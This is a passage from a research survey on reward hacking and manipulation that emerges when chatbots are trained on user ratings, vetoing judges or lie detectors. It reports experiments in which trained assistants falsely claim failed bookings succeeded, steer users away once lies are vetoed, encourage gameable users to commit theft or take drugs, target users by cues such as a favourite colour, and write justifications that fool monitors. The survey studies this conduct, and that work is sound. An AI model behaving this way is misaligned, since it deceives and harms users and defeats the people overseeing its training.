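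The last two columns show that suspicion does not fully solve the problem. When CUDA rarely installs, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but if the log doesn't mention CUDA, very suspicious users think the assistant is probably hiding a failure. Training then favours overjustification, in which the assistant makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This leaves the user 3.5 worse off. A detector with many false alarms could have a similar effect.

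Lang and colleagues prove that perceived and true value are equal when users know the assistant's policy exactly and reason perfectly. Users who knew that the assistant always hid errors would treat every silent log as a failure, and hiding would score 3.0 instead of 4.5. They call this case unrealistic. Even partial knowledge of an assistant's habits would help, but the benefit might not last, because users who saw the assistant become open could become less suspicious, and hiding would again earn higher ratings.

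A developer could also allow for the user's limited view when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated users whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four settings it produced the truly best policy where ordinary RLHF did not. The exception was the first setting in the table, where the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so a developer cannot infer from the ratings how much the user values each kind of success. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler measure of training the reward model on only what the rater saw, so that it doesn't attribute the rater's approval to details the rater didn't see.

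Neither approach addresses ratings that come too early, which Liang and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Agents with more tasks than measures

In the economic explanation, the rater doesn't have to be mistaken. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who pays a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, and teach the basic skills in the test instead. Some might go further, like a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

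In their model, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention become harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract has no performance pay at all. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, a fixed wage is better, because any bonus for speed draws all the builder's attention to speed. This also assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to train less strongly on ratings and rely on the base policy's existing good behaviour.

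The conclusion reverses if work on one task makes the other easier. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test scores improves both. Whether a partial measure does harm depends on how the measured and unmeasured work are related and on how much the measure leaves out.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. Four of their five axioms lead to the main result: output has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's effort is limited. (The fifth is about agents with many tools.) Let $w_i$ be the true worth of quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $s$ the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The agent behaves as if quality $i$ had the *effective weight*

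$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} s\,r_i + (1-s)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures quality } i \\ (1-s)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and divides its effort to maximise the weighted sum of the qualities, each of which has diminishing returns to effort. The *distortion index* $D_i = \tilde{w}_i/w_i$ compares the effective weight with the true one. It equals $1-s$ for every unmeasured quality and is higher for every measured one. It follows that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, normally puts in less, and produces less total value than it could.

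Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before release, since a developer can examine a reward model directly, whereas an employer can't do the same with a manager's judgement. For example, if raters can't reliably tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, user satisfaction will have too much weight relative to accuracy, and the index will predict sycophancy.

### Three qualities and one unit of effort

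Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, the output of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. Half of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation, which gives each quality it measures its true weight. An unmeasured quality therefore has half the effective weight of a measured one. With square roots, the best effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its weight, so a measured quality gets four times the effort of an unmeasured one.

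| Evaluation | Effort on first | Effort on second | Effort on third | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the first quality | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.633 |
| Measures the first two | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.667 |
| Ideal division of effort | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.732 |

Measuring the second quality raises the total and takes a third of the remaining effort away from the third quality.

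Measuring the second quality can also lower the total. If the third quality is worth twice as much as each of the others, the total falls from 2.333 to 2.309. A partial correction is therefore safest when the qualities it leaves out matter least, or when it doesn't draw effort away from them.

The example also shows a slip in the paper. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others, but Wang and Huang treat an index above 1 as the sign. With one measure, the first quality has an index of exactly 1 and still gets twice its ideal effort, because the other two each have an index of 0.5.

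Wang and Huang's second result is about agents that use tools, where each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds a quality to check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 50 qualities with 10 tools and 500 with 100 tools, so the share of qualities checked shrinks towards zero as tools are added, unless the number of checks grows with the square of the number of tools. They conclude that reward hacking grows without bound as this share shrinks.

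The shrinking coverage follows from their assumptions, but the growth in hacking does not. Low coverage does serious damage when training puts heavy weight on the few qualities it measures. In the square-root model with 100 equally valuable qualities, the agent achieves 9.95 out of a possible 10 when the evaluation measures one quality at its true weight, because the agent treats the other 99 alike and they make up nearly all the value. The total falls to 1.97 if the evaluation instead puts the weight of all 100 qualities on the one it measures.

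### What the claim of inevitability assumes

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". That claim is too strong for manipulation, because the result depends on several assumptions that a developer may be able to change or that may not apply to honesty.

One assumption is that a fixed share of the agent's motivation comes from the score. Wang and Huang would estimate this share by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, but it probably changes during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that gave an early and a late version of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's dishonesty hardly depended on the belief. The late version broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader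 rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The results for faking a log were similar. More reinforcement learning had apparently made honesty more dependent on the score. This strengthens the case for concern, but it also suggests that training can alter the dependence.

The model also assumes that all qualities compete for the same effort. This fits thoroughness, since an assistant that spends its time on polished formatting has less left for checking facts. It fits honesty less well, because admitting that a booking failed takes no more work than claiming it succeeded, and less than talking the user out of the trip. The assistant avoids the admission because users dislike the news, which Lang and colleagues' model describes better than competition for effort does. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion is weaker when work on a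 measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They argue that some distortion remains unless the link is perfect, but a small distortion might not matter much.

Finally, the evaluation stays the same while the agent adapts to it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about many attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can improve the attributes in its goal by running down the rest. If its optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, and under conditions the paper specifies, the designer can end up arbitrarily worse off. This is a harsher case than Wang and Huang's agent because the machine puts no value on anything outside its goal. Yet even this machine can leave the designer better off if the designer revises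 the goal at regular intervals to account for what the machine has run down. To do that, the designer must notice what is getting worse, which is difficult when nobody has flagged the manipulation.

### Overseers who anticipate or respond

The "equilibrium" in Wang and Huang's title is one agent's best response to a fixed evaluation. They leave repeated interaction to future work and offer only conjectures about agents that can degrade the evaluation. Other researchers have modelled the overseer as a player that also chooses its actions.

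*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a designer who chooses the reward in advance, knowing that the policy will follow the odds formula. In its example, a base policy gives a politically slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as rewards at $\beta = 1$ makes only 23% of replies neutral. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%. When rewards have an upper limit, the best rule gives the maximum to every reply that is better for the user than the trained policy's average, and nothing to replies that are worse. But the designer has to know what is good for the user. If the rule used raw ratings instead, it would give the maximum reward to the lie in the booking case.

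Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build on Lang and colleagues' model by adding a monitor that learns alongside the agent. The monitor reads the whole session and writes a critique, which a fixed verifier then checks. The monitor gains $c$ for correctly exposing a deception, gains nothing for correctly reporting that there was none, and loses $c$ otherwise. The agent receives a penalty for each confirmed deception. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalties exceed whatever the agent gains from the user's misjudgement, then in every equilibrium the agent doesn't deceive and the monitor reports correctly. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if its average score for any session and critique is always within $c/2$ of the right one and the penalties are still large enough.

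This is a counterexample to inevitability, but its conditions are demanding. The monitor must see the whole session, including the part that was previously hidden. The limit on the verifier's errors also applies to the worst case, not the average. If the verifier rejects every critique that calls discouraging a traveller deceptive, it gives a correct critique of this kind $-c$ instead of $+c$. That error of $2c$ is four times the limit, even if the verifier makes no other errors. Systematic blind spots are therefore as much of a problem here as they were for a fixed penalty.

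The method was also tested on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On role-playing tasks, it improved on the best competing method by 26.0% in reducing deception, and the gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. An adaptive monitor can therefore help in practice without meeting the conditions of the proof, at least with small models.

### Rules that make honest effort pay

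Research on *strategic classification* studies how people change their behaviour when they know the rule that will be used to judge them, as when applicants try to raise their credit scores. Earlier work tended to treat all such effort as gaming, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* when a rule can lead people to improve what the evaluator cares about.

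In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score but not how students earned them. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each score. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score only. Dishonesty is therefore the quickest way to raise either score alone. But matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is therefore the best use of time if the two scores are weighted suitably. If scores rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works, with the rest on homework.

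If cheating and copying each added 5, students could replace an hour of studying with 48 minutes of cheating and copying. No rule that rewards higher scores could then make them study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, such a rule can induce the desired effort unless the agent can replace it with less effort spent in other ways and do at least as well on every measure. If any such rule works, a weighted sum of the scores works too.

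In one model, students care only about the grade and the teacher never observes studying, yet the students can still end up studying full time. This cannot happen in Wang and Huang's model, because each unit of effort there improves only one quality. The two results are compatible, and together they show that an agent may still do something unmeasured if that takes the least effort to do well on several measures at once.

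For the booking assistant, the measures could be one rating at the end of the chat and another after the travel date. A false claim of success raises the first rating but sharply lowers the second, while honestly reporting the failure and then searching for another flight can do reasonably well on both. Talking the user out of the trip may also do well on both, because a user who stays at home may never learn that the booking failed. No weighting of the two ratings would fix this. The developer would need a third measure that the assistant cannot satisfy by steering the user, such as a check that it mentions every error its tools return.

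Keeping the rule secret is unlikely to help. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can infer a secret rule from its decisions, and each reward a model receives in training is the result of such a decision. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to agents who only partly know the rule and to measures that influence one another. It finds that suitable rules can be hard to compute even with full information. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how every action affects every measure, which a developer can't know for a form of manipulation nobody has thought of yet.

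## Experiments with simulated users

The formal models predict which replies a correction will favour, but not whether a language model will learn to give those replies during training or learn something else. Williams and colleagues tested this by training chatbots on simulated user ratings, first without a correction and then with several. Their study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the source of the booking case. It gives the most direct evidence that a partial correction can replace a manipulation the detector recognises with one it misses. It also includes a failure that looks much the same in the main results but has a different cause.

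### Four settings and a simulated rater

Most of the experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It had already had safety training, and its behaviour in these settings before the experiments was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening prompts, enough that no run had to repeat one.

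| Setting | Opening prompts | What the user brings | What tends to earn a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | A problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and a wish to give in to it | Approval, from some users |
| Booking | 12,800 | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | A reply without an error message |
| Risky advice | 25,600 | Doubts about trying something such as smoking | Advice that leads the user to try it |
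| Politics | 12,800 | A question that reveals a political view | Agreement with that view |

The assistant replied once per conversation in therapy talk and politics, and twice in the other two settings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user, rating each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. For risky advice, Llama's ratings were not realistic enough, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, instead. In that setting, a model also estimated how likely the user was to take the risk, and a random draw decided whether the user did. Users who took it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the chat more highly.

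The rater's instructions partly determine the results. In the booking setting, they include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." In the therapy-talk conversations about overspending, they state that some users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiments therefore test what training does to a chatbot when people rate this way, but don't estimate how often real people do.

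The booking assistant's instructions told it to give users a great experience and pointed out that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which comes close to hinting that it could hide errors. But the same instructions forbade it to give any ticket details that had not come from a successful tool call, so inventing a booking broke an explicit rule.

### How KTO turns ratings into updates

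Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, takes its name from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this into a training method. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

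This is positive if the policy under training gives the reply more often than the reference policy does. The reference point $z$ is the KL divergence between the two policies. Each labelled reply has a value

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\!\left(b(\rho - z)\right) & \text{for a good example} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\!\left(b(z - \rho)\right) & \text{for a bad example} \end{cases}$$

and training increases the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $b$ sets how quickly the value levels off. (The original paper writes $b$ as β. Like the weight of a KL penalty, it limits how far the policy moves.)

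Training pushes less hard on replies whose probability has already changed a lot, but a behaviour can change a good deal before the push fades. With $b = 0.1$, the setting Williams and colleagues used, the push on a good reply falls to 18% of its maximum once $\rho$ exceeds $z$ by 30. For a reply of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), a gap of that size means each token has become roughly 16% more likely.

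Each round took ten good and ten bad examples from every 160 conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably release that one.

The good and bad labels discard the size of the ratings, so a reply that users liked slightly better can count as much as one they loved. Because the 160 conversations also start from different prompts, a reply that the model gives very rarely can enter the training data if it pleases a user once. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point this out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They repeated three of the four settings with another algorithm, GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and so mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do.

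The main findings do not seem to depend on the details of KTO. In early experiments Williams and colleagues used a form of expert iteration, which imitates the best conversations and ignores the worst. It gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### What the models learned from uncorrected ratings

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. GPT-4o-mini measured most of it by scoring conversations for specific behaviours such as lying or encouraging harm. Risky advice was instead measured by how often the simulated user took the risk.

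In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wants permission to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing, and recommends watching the inventory so nobody notices. In political conversations, the model often agreed with users before training, and afterwards it agreed more often, even with the most extreme views. The model that gave risky advice learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of its users followed the advice.

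The booking assistant had three ways to avoid telling users that a booking had failed. Mostly it claimed that the booking had succeeded, but sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as though the tool had never run. So it was already steering some users away from booking before anyone introduced a veto.

The manipulation emerged without a search for manipulative replies. KTO samples only from the current policy, which was nearly harmless at the start of training. Williams and colleagues conclude that the method must be good at detecting subtle differences between mostly acceptable replies and reinforcing those that raise the rating.

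The same behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training less carefully for these models and regard the results as lower bounds. When they extended conversations to up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

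### Learning whom to mislead

In realistic therapy conversations, not everyone would reward harmful encouragement, since many people who struggle with drinking would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into *gameable* ones, who can be led to give good ratings by harmful means, and the rest. The assistant saw notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

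When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harm in conversations with them, while treating the vast majority of users properly. In their post about the study, the researchers say that the amount of harm done to gameable users hardly depended on how common they were. They suspect that the absolute number of such conversations matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data.

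A short calculation shows why a small share can be enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation so far. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by $G$ and lowers anyone else's by $L$. It raises the expected rating if

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,L$$

When $G$ and $L$ are equal, $p$ must exceed one half. If 2% of users are gameable, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. An explicit note about gullibility can easily meet that threshold, but a vague impression from the user's tone may not.

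The researchers varied the cue to see what the model needed to identify gameable users, who made up half of the users in these tests. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users had a lucky red armband or red cleats, and the others had a blue whistle or a blue stress ball. The model learned to mislead the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible, perhaps because a mention of gullibility makes a safety-trained model more careful. Removing sensitive traits from a chatbot's memory may therefore do little to prevent targeting if harmless-looking details correlate with how people rate.

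In another version, openings for gameable and other users were identical, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded during the chat. After training, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. The researchers estimate that the highest possible score was about 85%, not 100%, because without the note about gullibility, the model that scored harm did not count some milder encouragement, such as support for overspending. When the trained model can't identify its targets reliably, it also harms people who never rewarded the behaviour. Both figures would probably change if gameable users were rarer, because a model that is unsure about a user does best by acting on the overall share of users who are gameable.

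### Reasons for the rewarded behaviour

Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a scratchpad, a private space for reasoning before it replied, to see how it would justify its behaviour. The model had been trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of the users were gameable, and it had never used a scratchpad in training. Its reasoning nearly always supported the behaviour that training had rewarded, usually by appealing to the user's good. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model advised against the drug in one of 20 attempts.

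The models rarely wrote outright in their scratchpads about exploiting the user's dependence. Williams and colleagues call the more common pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of building arguments for a conclusion one already favours. They interpret it cautiously, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and because they needed an elaborate prompt to get more than vague explanations. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) applied much the same training recipe to models that reasoned during training. They found that such justifications became more common as training went on and increasingly led a small monitoring model to approve answers it would otherwise have flagged.

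The scratchpad also changed how the trained booking assistant behaved. The assistant typically invented a successful result when it had no scratchpad, whereas with one it invented nothing but still left out the error, reasoning that mentioning the error would not be helpful.

### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues first tried to correct the problem without changing the ratings. They mixed public safety data into every round of training, hoping to keep the model from exploring harmful replies. The data came from HH-RLHF and a similar dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with the preferred reply in each comparison used as a good example and the other as a bad one. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of training, harmful behaviour fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in therapy talk. A plausible reason is that the two sources of data do not conflict, since a model can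 tell a prompt from a safety dataset apart from a therapy session with a dependent user and learn to respond differently to each.

The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini as a detector that could veto conversations. It read only their text, not the model's internal activity. In the simplest design, it judged whether the assistant's replies were harmful, problematic and inappropriate. In another, it applied a long list of principles, including bans on misleading and manipulative behaviour. In a third, it scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed any conversation that scored above 2, roughly the untrained model's level in therapy conversations. The fourth used the same test as the first but added vetoed conversations to the bad examples, so that training actively discouraged them. The researchers also combined the third and fourth designs.

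Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, and reduced it more than safety data did. But no design was clearly the best, and combining them did not give the sum of their benefits. Williams and colleagues had expected much better results and investigated what had gone wrong.

### Steering that the judge let through

In the booking task, vetoes stopped the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Typically, it raised doubts about the trip or suggested alternatives without mentioning that the tool had failed.

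The researchers had expected vetoes to fail in this setting only if the judge could not see the tool calls. So they showed it the calls and told it that users could not see them. They also gave it "hiding information such as errors from the user" as an example of deception. This made little difference, and many of the conversations that passed the judge were still manipulative. The same was true of risky advice, where the judge often failed to recognise subtle nudging.

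The odds formula predicts this for a detector with a systematic blind spot. Using vetoed conversations as bad examples doesn't help with replies the judge never vetoes.

The judge was probably capable of recognising steering. GPT-4o-mini also measured how often the assistant steered users away, using a prompt that described the behaviour and explained how to score it. The same model could therefore find steering when asked about it specifically, but did not reliably veto it when asked about harm in general, even with a warning about hidden errors. The researchers knew to measure steering because they had seen it in earlier runs, and a developer who knew about it could have added it to the veto prompt. A developer facing an unfamiliar setting would have to discover it first.

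The tool's error message ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which may have made steering easier to learn. Changing the subject from flights to the destination's attractions partly complies with that instruction, as does suggesting other dates, so steering may have been more common in the base policy than it would be with an ordinary error message. The instruction does not excuse leaving out the error. Rerunning the experiment without that instruction would show how much it contributed to steering.

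Because the vetoes applied during training, the assistant learned to steer users without first learning to lie. After training, its scratchpad contained a plan to offer alternative suggestions and build trust, with no mention of a judge. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can redirect training towards unflagged manipulation, but not that the assistant kept a hidden disposition to lie.

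### Harm learned from mild conversations

In therapy talk and politics, the judge did detect the problem. The conversations it passed were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model trained on them still became harmful.

In their post, Williams and colleagues report that the share of vetoed conversations in therapy talk rose during training until it approached 100%. (In politics, about 25% was the most they expected, because only one of the four groups of users had views extreme enough to make vetoes likely.) The model was producing more of the behaviour the judge was meant to detect. If it had been learning to get past the judge, vetoes would have become rarer while the harm remained.

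They explain this as extrapolation from borderline cases. Suppose the judge passes both a reply that gently sympathises with a user's wish to drink and one that mentions the risks. If users consistently prefer the sympathetic reply, training favours it. The model may learn that more support for drinking is better in general, and start to recommend a drink outright. The judge vetoes that recommendation, but the veto does not train the model against it. KTO's labels ignore the size of the ratings, so even a slight preference between two mild replies can teach this lesson as strongly as a large one.

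The odds formula can't produce this result because it leaves out generalisation between replies. Under the formula, a veto on outright encouragement keeps such replies out of the optimum, however much users like mild sympathy.

The experiment does not rule out a less interesting explanation. The judge blocked most harmful conversations, but the few it missed may have earned very high ratings and taught the model to be harmful. Williams and colleagues compared average levels of harm before and after filtering, which can't show how much those few examples contributed. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have people check every conversation that passes, remove the harmful ones, and train again. If the model still became harmful, the mild examples would have to be responsible.

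Running the same judge on the released chatbot would block most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and politics. In therapy talk, it might also block nearly every reply to a gameable user, which would make the chatbot useless to them but would at least alert the developer. In booking, the judge would let steering through and would rarely alert the developer.

Better detection would help with booking but would not be enough for therapy talk, where the judge already caught most of the harm. If the extrapolation account is right, the ratings of acceptable replies need attention too, because training can go wrong whenever slightly worse replies consistently earn slightly better ratings. Williams and colleagues think preventing this would be much harder than ensuring there are no harmful examples.

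### Benchmarks that missed the change

Developers usually test a model on standard benchmarks before releasing it, so the researchers ran their trained models on three. The first measures sycophancy using 1,070 quiz questions, each asked with and without a hint about which answer the user believes. The second tests whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics becomes kinder when users say they like the work or wrote it. The third measures toxic language in the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences, each completed 25 times.

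Benchmark scores rose slightly for the therapy and politics models trained only with gameable users. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the model scored about the same as the untrained model. The risky-advice model became less sycophantic on the benchmarks while its advice became more harmful. Adding safety data to the therapy training improved the scores considerably but did not make the model much safer with users, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

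Quiz questions and half-finished sentences contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour, such as a dependent user looking for permission. This is a more likely reason for the unchanged scores than the models' habits being too narrow to show up elsewhere, because those habits carried over to topics the models had not met in training, and in some cases to other settings. For example, the model trained on risky advice consistently lied about failed bookings, although it had never trained on a booking.

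A commenter on the researchers' post suggested running the benchmarks with notes describing a gameable user. The researchers guessed that sycophancy and toxicity scores would then be much worse, but had not checked. They thought that tests covering all users' stored memories would be affordable and would find some of the harm, though probably not all, because such testing resembles running the vetoes on a released model. Such a test also needs to include the right cue. With the colour cue, for example, a tester who tried only notes about gullibility might find nothing.

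Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores before training predict how much harm a model will learn. They compared seven safety measures across 11 models, and only sycophancy was a strong predictor, and only for risky advice. The rank correlation there was −0.87, meaning that models that scored as less sycophantic at the start tended to learn less harmful behaviour. The same score predicted almost nothing in therapy talk. Sampling replies from the models before training did not help much either. Three models in one family initially treated gameable and other users the same, but one of them ended up worse than the two smallest models in the family.

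### How much depends on the simulation

Simulated users provided all the ratings in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that repeatedly releasing such models to collect ratings from real people would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, possibly unethical. They add that concurrent work with human raters found similar effects in less sensitive tasks. They also argue that the simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority of users, because the models learned to target such users even when they made up 2% of the total.

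That is a good answer for therapy talk, where it was tested. It is weaker for booking, where every simulated user disliked errors. No honest reply could rate as well as a dishonest one, so training could not have produced honesty unless the judge caught every dishonest alternative. Real customers might rate "the system is down, shall I try again in an hour?" quite well. The booking result therefore depends heavily on how much real people mark down honest bad news, which simulated ratings can't establish.

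The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for the booking tool always to fail and for risky actions always to go well. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The constant failures may matter less than they seem to, because the assistant can see whether the tool has failed and so could learn to hide errors only in those conversations, much as it learned to mislead only users who liked red. But nobody tested this, and rarer failures would provide fewer examples to learn from.

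Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how simulated and human users talk to AI agents. Simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for humans, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. These figures describe what users write, not how they rate, but they suggest that a chatbot trained on simulated users learns from conversations with users who are more polite and ask more questions than real people do. Ratings may vary just as much with the choice of simulator. When Eshuijs and colleagues had a second language model re-rate replies from their own experiments, the two models' rankings agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.57, but their scores were within one point of each other only 12% of the time.

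The measurement of harm is better supported. Eshuijs and colleagues rated 150 replies without knowing their evaluation model's scores. The model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as their own ratings agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Where the ratings differed, the model's tended to indicate less harm. Its average score for risky advice was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with their 3.3. The model was a successor to the one Williams and colleagues used, so the check does not apply exactly to their results, but it found no sign that language models exaggerate the harm.

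### A follow-up with eleven models

Eshuijs and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on therapy conversations, risky advice and politics. In each setting, half of the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies became to gameable users than to the rest.

The harm emerged again, though not in every model. In therapy talk, larger models learned much less of it, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In risky advice and politics, larger models tended to learn more of it, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72, though the figure for politics depends heavily on one or two models. Size alone therefore indicates little about how a model will respond to gameable ratings.

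To find out why two similar settings gave opposite results, the researchers changed risky advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. They then added explicit notes about the user's vulnerability and removed differences in writing style between gameable and other users, and the pattern came close to that of therapy talk. Larger models seem to respond better to plain signs that caution is needed, but they also seem better at noticing and exploiting the tone of someone who wants approval.

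The protection in therapy talk came from safety training. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size learned little or no harmful behaviour. In the earlier study, however, a safety-trained model became harmful within a few rounds. The algorithm may explain part of the difference. GRPO compared five replies to each prompt, so a harmful reply that the model almost never gives would rarely come up, whereas KTO could pick one out of 160 conversations.

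The simulated users in this study also rewarded some good behaviour. In therapy talk and risky advice, replies that asked the user questions tended to get higher ratings, and several of the larger therapy models got high ratings while encouraging little harm. A model can get good ratings from a gameable user without doing harm, and if it finds a harmless way first, it may never learn the harmful one.

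These experiments did not include the booking assistant or any vetoes, so they don't bear on the switch from lying to steering. They do support the finding that models learn harmful behaviour from gameable ratings, and they show that this depends on the model and the setting. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) offers a loose parallel. Researchers trained a model to write realistic conversation, using a small language model as the judge, and the model learned to get high scores with very long replies, needless questions and repetition. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of the simpler tricks, but others appeared. All of the tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which the researchers had not used in training because of its cost. The case involves no users and no deception, and the paper mentions it only briefly. But it suggests that models other than the booking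 assistant also replace one trick with another, and that a developer's budget for judges may affect how often this happens.

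## Experiments that train against detected deception or reward hacking

The experiments with simulated users didn't measure how much manipulation the vetoing judge caught, so they can't show how accurate a detector has to be. Other researchers have trained models using a detector whose accuracy they set in advance, then counted the lies that remained. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) was the first large study of this kind. Depending on the conditions, the same method produced models that were mostly honest or models that lied almost all the time.

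### A test with known lies

The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each has background information for the assistant, a user's question about it, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the fault. The deceptive reply says nothing unusual has happened and that usage is up 12%. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information. The experiments therefore cover outright lies but not omission or pressure, and an assistant that talked a user out of a trip without contradicting the background information could count as truthful.

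The detector is a linear probe that reads the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels. Lowering its threshold for flagging a reply catches more lies but also flags more truthful replies. At a threshold that caught more than 99% of lies, it flagged over 10% of truthful replies.

They used the detector only when labelling the training data. Cheap labellers, like the users of the booking assistant, don't notice lies and prefer them to the truth. When the detector flags a reply, an expert labeller checks it and marks it down if it is a lie. Both kinds of labeller were simulated, with a reward of 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers then choose a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for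 caught lies, but 12% matches their rewards and is the figure in a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.)

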